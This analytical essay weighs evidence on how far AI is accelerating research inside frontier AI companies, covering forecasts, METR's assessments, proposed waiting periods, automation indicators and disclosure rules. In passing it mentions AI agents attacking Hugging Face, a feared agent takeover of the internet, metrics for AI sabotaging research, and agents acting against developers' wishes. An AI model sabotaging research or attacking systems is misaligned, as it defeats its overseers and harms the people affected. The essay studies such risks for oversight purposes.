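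The fizzle model starts the same way, and AI may end up doing nearly all the research. But that work doesn't improve AI enough for the gains to keep compounding, so capabilities level off fairly early. This could happen, for example, because each new idea needs more chips than the last. The fizzle model fits the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that better AI models have not, on average, raised research productivity enough to keep progress accelerating.

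In the Amdahl's law model, AI speeds up some kinds of work, and the remaining work limits overall progress. Agents might write the code and run the experiments while people still have to come up with new research programs and operate the data centres, which would keep progress at a manageable pace. This is the simplest explanation of why producing eight times as much code probably made Anthropic's researchers only two or three times as productive.

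In the expanding pie model, research tasks keep growing in number, because whenever AI takes over some of the work, people find that further progress needs something new that AI can't do yet. Research may become very fast, but people remain central to it. The "meta-work" of keeping track of many AI agents at Anthropic is a good example, since nobody had to do it before the agents existed. But it supports the model only as long as people have to do it, and Anthropic already uses AI systems to filter the alerts from its monitoring.

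None of the four models assumes frictionless automation. Even the compounding model includes bottlenecks, which AI overcomes one after another. Different models can also fit the same laboratory at different times. Amdahl's law might fit Anthropic well in 2026 but stop fitting once agents can judge for themselves which experiments are worth running.

### Evidence that fits both sides

Participants with strong views mostly fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every domain, and the other expected slower progress that would level off earlier. Toner and colleagues concluded that it would be difficult to tell in advance which camp is right, because each camp's assumptions let it treat contrary evidence as temporary.

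For example, the best models of the time struggled to operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress sees this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames the software that connects the model to the computer and predicts a sudden improvement once somebody fixes it.

Evidence that seems to support fast progress can also fit a slower forecast. Someone who expects fast progress might point out that AI can do a growing share of research tasks, and argue that this should help automate the rest. Someone who expects slower progress can reply that these tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so automating them quickly only means reaching the difficult ones sooner.

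The same argument continued in 2026, this time about AI writing research papers rather than using a mouse and keyboard. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues. A sceptic could take this as evidence that AI lacks the judgement for open-ended research, while an optimist could answer that better training might stop agents from giving up on ideas so early.

Either reply could be correct, but both sides can give theirs without saying what would change their minds. An optimist who blames the software should be able to predict how good the agents will be a year after somebody improves it, and a sceptic who thinks the remaining tasks are different in kind should be able to name some that agents will still fail at by then.

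### Forecasts with dates

Some forecasters do make testable predictions, and the AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that, by their numerical measures, real progress was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of AI progress from 2025 to 2027. They later raised that figure to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that agents were improving at coding faster than the three had expected. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts hardly changed in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

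METR's estimate then led to a much bigger change in forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning roughly AI so capable that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

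The group credits AI with 80% of METR's doubling, which makes AI progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The group had expected fast progress and was still surprised, so its model had been wrong by its own standards. It had not simply fitted the new evidence into its existing view.

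By Greenblatt's formula, an AI progress speedup of 1.7 requires a researcher uplift of about 3.7, which is close to the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff poll. If one instead starts from METR's lower figure of 1.4x, which includes other companies' models, and again credits AI with 80% of it, the uplift is only about 2, which is between the figures that Kwa and Rush defended. People can therefore disagree a lot about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers just because they disagree about which models METR should compare.

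Lifland and colleagues also get quite different dates from different ways of extending the trends.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that reach a speedup of 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Continuing the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continuing the rise in the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
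| Continuing the growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The full model gives the earliest date mainly because it starts from a higher level of research taste and includes a continuing speedup from automation. The other three methods leave out any further speedup, yet two of them still give a date in 2027. So a person can reject the full model and still expect a superhuman AI researcher soon. But they have to accept that measures of taste or automation can be extended that far, and tests of taste have mostly used problems that can be scored quickly and reliably.

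Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) dispute this last assumption in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Since METR measured mostly the first kind, the doubling it found could be right even if agents are no closer to running a research program. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research regularly with better models. If expert reviewers start accepting the agents' papers, it will be much harder to argue that the gap is still growing.

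Other disagreements are mostly about probabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody acts to slow development. His forecast differs from the AI Futures Project's by perhaps a year, and both accept METR's evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and points out that, on a simple extrapolation of the trend, superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

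Later events could settle part of the disagreement between the two camps. If companies still need their human researchers at the end of 2028, the forecast of 2027 will have been wrong. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a slowdown could later be used to excuse a wrong forecast. But it expects Anthropic's measures so far to delay progress by a few weeks at most, so those measures could not explain an error of a year or more.

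Experts shown the same evidence still disagree partly because the compounding and fizzle models both predict rising automation and faster research for a while. The models differ on whether the gains continue once AI does nearly all the work. No laboratory has reached that point, so evidence can't yet settle the disagreement.

Experts can disagree about whether even a numerical threshold has been met. As Cotra explains it, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's doubling threshold requires progress to reach twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause of the doubling. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks METR's figures show that it already has. Cotra seems right if the whole doubling counts, but if only AI's own contribution counts, the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7x falls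 short. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold, though METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

### Research speed and effects on society

In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly, in his view, because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Kapoor and colleagues hold that the transformation of society will be "bottlenecked by the speed of human and organizational change" more than by progress in capabilities. They could both be right, because Amodei is describing research inside AI companies and Kapoor and colleagues are describing what happens to everybody else.

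Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and people who treat existing institutions as fixed, and they ask whether trials themselves could become faster. The view goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay from April 2025. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they also consider "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects.

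Toner and colleagues report a similar disagreement at the workshop. Some participants thought it obvious that an AI good enough to do AI research would be good at most other things as well. Others thought it would first need a lot of data from each new field. The answer depends partly on how much data an AI needs to learn a new task, and partly on how far it can replace real-world trial and error with simulations or automated experiments. An AI that learns new fields slowly could transform AI research some time before it had much effect on other industries, which could give governments time to respond.

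The lag can also mislead outsiders. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who points out that AI has not yet automated any white-collar job end to end and thinks this is probably a year or two away. An outsider who concludes from this that research inside AI companies still moves at a human pace is relying on the wrong evidence. It would be just as mistaken to conclude from METR's doubling that offices and hospitals are changing twice as fast.

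The forecasts themselves can make this distinction unclear. Besides the superhuman AI researcher, the AI Futures Project forecasts an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work, and its members put the chance of one before 2028 at 35–65%. They are forecasting when such an AI would exist, and companies might take years to reorganise around it. Mowshowitz lists several other things people may mean when they say how much time is left, including the time until an effect on the physical world and the time until people no longer take part in AI research.

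However, slow organisations don't delay every effect of AI. A hospital has to decide to adopt a new tool, but a cyberattack doesn't need its target's agreement. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet. The speed of research matters a great deal for that risk, even if the economy adapts slowly. Kapoor and colleagues would address the risk mainly by making society more resilient, which also takes time.

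### How much time would a waiting period buy?

At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model for this research, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that this wait could grow over time.

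What a wait achieves depends on how much the newest model adds to research, because researchers can keep using the previous one. Suppose each new model takes 240 days of research at the speed people work without AI. Suppose also that the developer's previous model didn't speed up research, its newest model doubles the speed, and each later model doubles it again.

| | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
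|---|---|---|---|
| Next model | 120 days | 127 days | 150 days |
| Second model | 60 days | 67 days | 90 days |
| Third model | 30 days | 37 days | 60 days |
| Total | 210 days | 231 days | 300 days |

The 14-day wait delays research by only seven days per model, because the older model does half as much research in that time as the new one would have. These delays add up over several models, so the total can exceed 14 days.

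If each new model made research only 10% faster than the last, a 14-day wait would delay each model by little more than one day, and a 60-day wait would delay it by between five and six. People who accept the Amdahl's law model should therefore expect a waiting period to cause very little delay, though they also see less danger of research running out of control. Those who expect compounding gains should expect a longer delay from the same rule. The two groups can agree on every fact about Anthropic's present research and still disagree about whether the rule is worth having.

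The published estimates come from models that include compounding.

| Wait | Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland) | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later | – |

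The first two columns come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the last from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The delays grow from left to right because later milestones come after more generations of models. The fairly close agreement between the two analyses is weak confirmation, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model. The group's modelling had also recently underestimated how much AI was speeding up research. If new AI models help more than the takeoff model assumes, a wait should cause a longer delay, as in the example.

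Lifland makes some generous assumptions about the rule. The 60–90 day estimate assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If a company had to wait only after major new models, it could keep using the small improvements, and the delay would be shorter. The 14-day estimate assumes that Anthropic keeps waiting throughout the period of rapid acceleration, although it has promised to wait only as an experiment. All of Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges.

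Gould and Bostock compare their result with Amodei's hope that slowing down could buy "an extra year or two" for safety work. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is much harsher about the 14-day version, comparing it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capabilities. Even if all capabilities research stopped for 14 days after each one, the total delay would be only 84 days.

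Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. The estimate is small because it assumes that research continues during the delay. The postponed training run can use whatever researchers discover in that time, so the resulting model can be better.

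Amodei, on the other hand, calls the same delay "very substantial" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He is comparing it with the gap between the leading American companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks can be a large part of Anthropic's lead and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. That could slow the research itself, which an estimate of the pretraining delay alone doesn't include.

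The AI Futures Project and Amodei also disagree about how long it would take to reduce the risk and whether to pause, so they could recommend different policies even if they agreed exactly on how fast Anthropic's research is moving. Amodei thinks that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, and wants a pause as soon as possible.

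The estimates also depend on details that a law would have to settle. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) would let a developer keep training a model during the wait but use it only for safety tests. If the rule also stopped training, the delay would be longer, and developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Patel would start the 60 days only when the developer releases the model to the public, arguing that a model too risky to release is too risky to use for building its successor. That version could currently have a much larger effect than estimated, because Anthropic has paused general releases and the 60 days would not begin for any new frontier model until the pause ended.

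## What evidence would show a developer's actual research speed?

The most direct evidence would be a developer's log of when each research idea was proposed and when the company adopted or abandoned it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main accounts of their research contain no such log. They include figures on code and agent use, but these could rise steeply whether research had become 1.5 times or ten times as fast. METR came closer in autumn 2026 by measuring how quickly Anthropic's models improve, though Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version.

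### Evidence that separates the explanations

Heuer, who warned CIA analysts against mirror imaging, also devised a procedure for weighing evidence called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every reasonable explanation, then uses a table to compare how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Evidence that fits all of them equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them. Heuer compares it to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but is little help in working out which illness it is.

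The analyst then tries to rule explanations out and tentatively accepts the one with the least evidence against it. Counting the evidence in favour would be less reliable, because people can nearly always find more facts that fit their favourite explanation. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion depends on one or two doubtful pieces of evidence and notes what future evidence would change it.

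The competing explanations are the human-pace assumption, the frictionless-automation assumption and partial acceleration. Many of the best-known figures fit more than one of them. For example, eight times as much code per engineer is hard to reconcile with an unchanged human team, but it fits both of the other explanations.

### Ten indicators

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for AI R&D automation. Five come from experiments:

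- how well AI does on research tasks
- how it compares with people and with mixed teams
- how often a company's checks catch an AI that has instructions to sabotage research
- how prone models are to misbehave
- how much less compute they need each year for the same performance

Two of the nine kinds of evidence come from staff surveys, about productivity and about AI's part in high-stakes decisions. Three come from daily operations and cover how researchers spend their time, how many defects AI's work contains, and how often AI has tried to undermine real research. The other four are the number of researchers, how compute is used, compute's share of spending, and the list of things agents may do without approval.

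Most of these metrics show how much of the research AI does or how well people supervise it. Chan and colleagues describe only compute efficiency as tracking AI progress directly.

CSET's workshop also produced a list, in which Toner and colleagues include how often people step in on various tasks. They suggest comparing the compute used for experiments designed mainly by people with the compute used for those designed mainly by AI, which would indicate how far a company's leaders trust the agents' research taste. They also suggest counting the improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author. Neither list includes the time from an idea to an adopted result.

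The next table takes ten indicators, mostly from the two lists, and sets out roughly what each explanation predicts.

| Indicator | Human pace | Partial acceleration | Frictionless automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | Rises slowly | Rises many times over | Rises many times over |
| Time from idea to adopted result | Stays the same | Falls, but waiting takes up much of what remains | Falls as steeply as coding time |
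| Compute needed for a fixed performance | Falls at the old rate | Falls somewhat faster | Falls many times faster |
| Researchers' use of time | Mostly coding and debugging | Mostly directing agents, checking and deciding | Hardly any time on individual projects |
| Human interventions per long task | Frequent | Frequent | Rare |
| Agents' share of R&D compute | Small | Growing | Large |
| Number of researchers | Grows if the company wants more research | Steady or growing | Can fall without slowing research |
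| Compute's share of R&D spending | Changes only with prices and training plans | Rises | Approaches 100% |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Almost none | AI advises and people decide | AI's proposals usually go through unchanged |
| Costly steps agents may take alone | None | A few | Most |

The time from idea to adopted result and the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance are the only rows that measure speed directly. The other rows describe how the work is done, which is weaker evidence of speed. A company could let agents make every decision and still progress slowly because the agents made bad decisions.

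Even a crude measurement of the compute indicator would separate the explanations, because efficiency improvements multiply. Suppose a developer's researchers used to cut the compute needed for a certain test score to a third every year. If research became 1.5 times as fast, they would fit a year and a half of the old progress into one year, and the compute would fall to about a fifth (3^1.5 is about 5.2). If research became ten times as fast, the compute would fall to less than a fifty-thousandth.

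It is harder to tell what caused a fall in cost. Better algorithms, better data and larger training runs can all improve the measured efficiency, and Chan and colleagues warn that the metric does not distinguish between them. The metric also does not capture the best score that models can reach. For example, the cost of scoring 50% on a test might keep falling while the developer's best model stayed at 75%. A proper measurement can require training models that the company has no other use for, although a rough estimate from existing training runs would still be informative.

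The time from idea to adopted result is easier to understand, but measuring it only on recent ideas can make research look faster than it is. Suppose half of a company's successful ideas take 20 days to adopt and the other half take 100, for an average of 60. Somebody who looks only at ideas proposed in the past 60 days will find that every adopted idea took 20 days, because the slow ones are still in progress. The company would seem three times as fast as it is. To avoid this error, the company would have to follow every idea from a given month until it was adopted or abandoned.

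Compute's share of R&D spending can also rise without any automation. If a company spends $8 billion on compute for R&D and $2 billion on staff and other R&D costs, compute's share is 80%. If it doubles its compute spending to train a bigger model and changes nothing else, the share rises to 89%.

Outsiders are more likely to misread the number of researchers than any other indicator. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each person more productive and the remaining human tasks limit the pace of everything else. A company that is hiring may therefore be automating quickly. Toner and colleagues add that companies might sideline their researchers some time before changing whom they hire or fire, so the number of researchers could change too late to be a useful indicator.

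The last table in this group shows who can see each indicator and how it could mislead. "Public" means outsiders can already find or estimate the indicator, "disclosable" means a company could publish a summary without revealing much, and "confidential" means the figure would reveal the company's strategy. The labels mostly follow Chan and colleagues' ratings of how sensitive each metric is.

| Indicator | Availability | How it could mislead |
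|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | Public at some developers | Agents may write longer or less useful code |
| Time from idea to adopted result | Disclosable | The company may be trying easier ideas |
| Compute needed for a fixed performance | Disclosable | Data and larger training runs affect it too |
| Researchers' use of time | Disclosable | Tracking software misses thinking away from the screen |
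| Human interventions per long task | Disclosable, and OpenAI has published some figures | People may step in less because they have stopped checking |
| Agents' share of R&D compute | Confidential | A more efficient model does the same work with less compute |
| Number of researchers | Public in outline | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
| Compute's share of R&D spending | Disclosable | Dearer chips or waste would raise it |
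| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Confidential | Staff may play down AI's part to protect their reputations |
| Costly steps agents may take alone | Disclosable in outline | Exceptions may be common, and approval may be a formality |

### Combining two pieces of evidence

Heuer's basic table needs no numbers, but probabilities make it easier to see how pieces of evidence combine. All the numbers in this example are invented.

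An outsider first considers the three explanations equally likely: human pace, partial acceleration and frictionless automation. Then a developer reports a large rise in code. The outsider thinks this had a 10% chance of happening under human pace and an 80% chance under either of the others. Later the developer reports that people often have to step in when agents work on long tasks. The outsider gives that an 80% chance under human pace or partial acceleration, and a 10% chance under frictionless automation.

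To update, the outsider multiplies the probability they gave each explanation by the chance of seeing the new evidence if that explanation were true, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

| | Human pace | Partial acceleration | Frictionless automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of a large rise in code | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Belief after the rise in code | 6% | 47% | 47% |
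| Chance of frequent intervention | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Belief after both | 10% | 80% | 10% |

The rise in code nearly rules out human pace but doesn't distinguish partial acceleration from frictionless automation. The interventions are much less dramatic news, but they do distinguish the two, because they make frictionless automation less likely. The probability it loses is split between the other two explanations, so the probability of human pace rises slightly, from 6% to 10%, even though the interventions fit human pace no better than partial acceleration.

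The result depends on the guesses. If agents often stop to ask for a password, people might step in frequently even at a laboratory where nothing else slowed the research. An outsider who therefore raised the 0.1 for frictionless automation to 0.3 would get 8%, 67% and 25%. Partial acceleration would still be the best explanation, but by a much smaller margin.

A more serious problem is that real indicators are not independent. Suppose the developer also reports a large rise in the number of code changes, and the outsider again uses probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8. The outsider's belief in human pace drops from 10% to about 1%. But lines of code and code changes come from the same work, so anyone who knew about the rise in lines should have expected code changes to rise too. The outsider should instead use the probability of the second figure given both the explanation and the first figure.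 If that probability is 95% under every explanation, the beliefs should stay at 10%, 80% and 10%. A dozen charts of agent use may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

Combining figures from different companies can also mislead. The eightfold rise in code comes from Anthropic, and the finding that people stepped in on more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks comes from OpenAI. Together they look just like the example, but they don't describe any one laboratory, and Anthropic's agents may need more or less help than OpenAI's.

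Even an outsider who is 80% confident in partial acceleration would not know the actual speed, since the term covers both research that is 1.2 times as fast and research that is five times as fast. To narrow it down, the outsider would have to split partial acceleration into several explanations, one for each range of speeds, and look for evidence that distinguishes them. The log of ideas or the compute indicator would help much more with this than code and interventions, which would help little.

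### Taking something away

Another way to find out how much a tool contributes is to compare a team's output before and after losing it. METR's second trial ran into trouble because programmers didn't want to give up AI. In a natural experiment, nobody has to volunteer to give up the tool, because something like an outage, a security rule or a shortage of chips takes it away.

Comparing a team's output with and without agents can mislead, because output may have been changing anyway. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team adopts 12 improvements in an ordinary month with agents, then nine in a month without them. Dividing 12 by nine suggests that agents make the team 1.33 times as productive. But a similar team that kept its agents went from 10 improvements to 11 over the same period, a rise of 10%. With agents, the first team would probably have risen by 10% too, to about 13.2,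 so the better estimate is 13.2 divided by nine, or 1.47.

The estimate can be too low or too high. Results often come from experiments that began weeks earlier, so a short outage may hardly affect them even if the agents are very valuable. Researchers might also put off their coding until the agents return. On the other hand, people who haven't written code for months may be slower without agents than they were before agents existed, which would exaggerate the gain from agents. If the company removes only its newest model, staff can use the previous one, so the loss measures only the difference between the two.

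When OpenAI restricted a model in the summer of 2026, teams also had to rebuild their workflows and moved much of the compute to other models. A fall in output would have reflected these changes as well as the loss of the model, so it would have been difficult to tell how much the loss alone had slowed research.

Removing a block of compute could help show how much research depends on chips. If compute's exponent in Greenblatt's formula is 0.45, cutting experiment compute by a fifth should reduce research output by about 10%. If it is two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill's spending data suggest, output should fall by about 14%. A developer would probably need many such cuts to tell 10% from 14%, since research output varies a lot from month to month.

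Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Staff would work with the old model for those two weeks and then switch, so the company could compare research speed before and after each switch. Testing an idea may take longer than two weeks, so the comparison would work best for quick steps such as debugging.

None of this would be useful unless the developer kept the right records from before the change happened. It would need to know which teams lost what and when, and what they used instead. It would also need the start and end dates of every experiment, the number of adopted results and the size of each improvement, the time staff spent on emergency work, and the length of the queues for chips and review. It should decide in advance which measure counts, because with enough measures to choose from, it could find one showing almost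 any speedup.

### Outsiders with inside access

One outside organisation has already used private data to estimate a developer's progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between mid-August and the end of October, reviewing data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

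METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the about a year since October 2025, the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval rules out both an unchanged pace and a tenfold gain, so it favours partial acceleration. But it covers only the statistical uncertainty in one analysis of the data, and METR would not be surprised if the truth were nearer 1.3 or 3. The figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

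Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, which sounds like a measurement of the research itself. METR measured how fast the models' scores rose on well-specified tasks, then judged how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Its assessment is therefore indirect evidence of research speed, and it covers only one company.

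Lorica notes that METR had restricted access to internal systems and unreleased models, and that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published assessment. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell roughly how much evidence is missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly.

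Access to a developer's private reports can add detail missing from the public versions. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speedup from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

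Anthropic's public statement that the number was below two matched its best guess, so it wasn't false. But a reader might imagine 1.2, and wouldn't know that the company thought the number might already have passed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That wording would have given competitors nothing useful, so it is hard to defend the vaguer version as a way to protect confidential information.

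Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR in October. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public. If the narrower rules also apply to future work on research speed, METR should be able to publish more of its evidence.

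OpenAI announced a similar scheme in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Whether any of them measures research speed depends on the scope it agrees with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Delays matter more for research speed than for most subjects, because a six-month-old figure may describe a way of working that the company has abandoned.

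Most of METR's other reviews have been about risk. In October 2026, it reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, which covers models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited abilities. That review did not measure research speed, but private evidence again mattered, because examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker. METR's separate review of the report's section on automated R&D, published in November, is more relevant to research speed. For that review, METR saw a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data.

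Private access doesn't help much if the company hasn't collected the right data. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk from automating R&D. METR agreed with the conclusion but not the reasoning, and thought the staff survey behind it provided little evidence. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot well before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some private material that METR had kept from an earlier review, including a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Even with this material, METR recommended that Anthropic report other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

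Comparing companies would be more useful than reporting on each separately, and one precedent suggests that this is possible. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the same pilot exercise and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The exercise assessed the risk that agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. A similar exercise on research speed would need the companies to define terms such as "experiment" and "intervention" in the same way, which they don't do now.

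### Reporting rules

Toner and colleagues concluded that neither the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI, did much to reveal indicators of R&D automation. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but they can do so without stating how fast their research is. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, but it may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

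Voluntary promises are no more specific. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. An auditor could measure research speed, but a company can keep the pledge without requesting that measurement.

OpenAI supports a stronger rule, under which it and other companies would have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. The rule's value would depend on which measures it required. OpenAI describes the amount of code as easy to gather but hard to interpret, and thinks agents' success rates could be more useful, though they are more complex to develop and check. If companies had to report only the amount of code and agent use, they would publish a lot of data that fits both partial acceleration and frictionless automation.

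The same applies to rules that take effect at a threshold. In a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that planners should rethink their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. That threshold is a sensible warning sign, but it doesn't measure speed. By Amdahl's law, a company that automated half of its research might be at most twice as fast, and one that automated nearly all of it might still be held up by a single human decision.

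Governments could also get information privately. Toner and colleagues mention voluntary technical partnerships with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and compulsory powers such as the Defense Production Act. They suggest detailed reports for the government and general ones for the public. They also discuss protection for whistleblowers, because most existing laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and automating research quickly isn't illegal.

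Compulsory reporting has drawbacks, however. People with government experience said at the workshop that AI companies had been willing to share information informally. A strict legal duty could give company lawyers more control over what staff disclose, and it could write into law indicators that soon become outdated. The second objection is strong, given how much the meaning of "lines of code" changed within 2026.

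### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have some good reasons to keep this information private. Anthropic says that some of it could help malicious actors and that compute and training information is commercially sensitive. People who worry about the speed of AI development have particular reason to accept Anthropic's argument for redacting METR's assessment, because publishing methods for faster research would speed up the whole industry.

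That argument applies much better to some indicators than to others. A breakdown of compute by use could show a competitor that giving agents more chips is worthwhile. A description of how agents divide up their work could be even more useful to copy. But a statement that the developer now takes 60% as long as it did a year ago to decide whether the average idea works would reveal a result without the method. A competitor might learn that automation is worth the investment, but it has probably concluded that already.

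Companies also have less respectable reasons to share selectively. Toner and colleagues mention wanting to attract investment, and Chan and colleagues mention fearing government intervention. Either way, outsiders would need someone independent to check the underlying data, even if the public saw only one number.

Sarma and colleagues think developers are in the best position to track automation, and consider outside guesses from indirect signals "far less reliable". But they see a collective-action problem, because a company that published its figures alone could face competitive, regulatory and reputational disadvantages. They propose that developers use standard formats and coordinate, either voluntarily or with a government's help. If every company had to publish the same measure on the same day, none would be at a disadvantage for being open.

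Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish them as industry-wide aggregates. Aggregates give companies less protection when the industry is small. If only two developers report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. Averages can also hide what outsiders most need to know. If four developers' research hasn't sped up at all and a fifth's has become three times as fast, the average speedup is only 1.4 times. A government with the separate figures would notice the fifth company, but readers of the published average would think the whole industry had sped up modestly.
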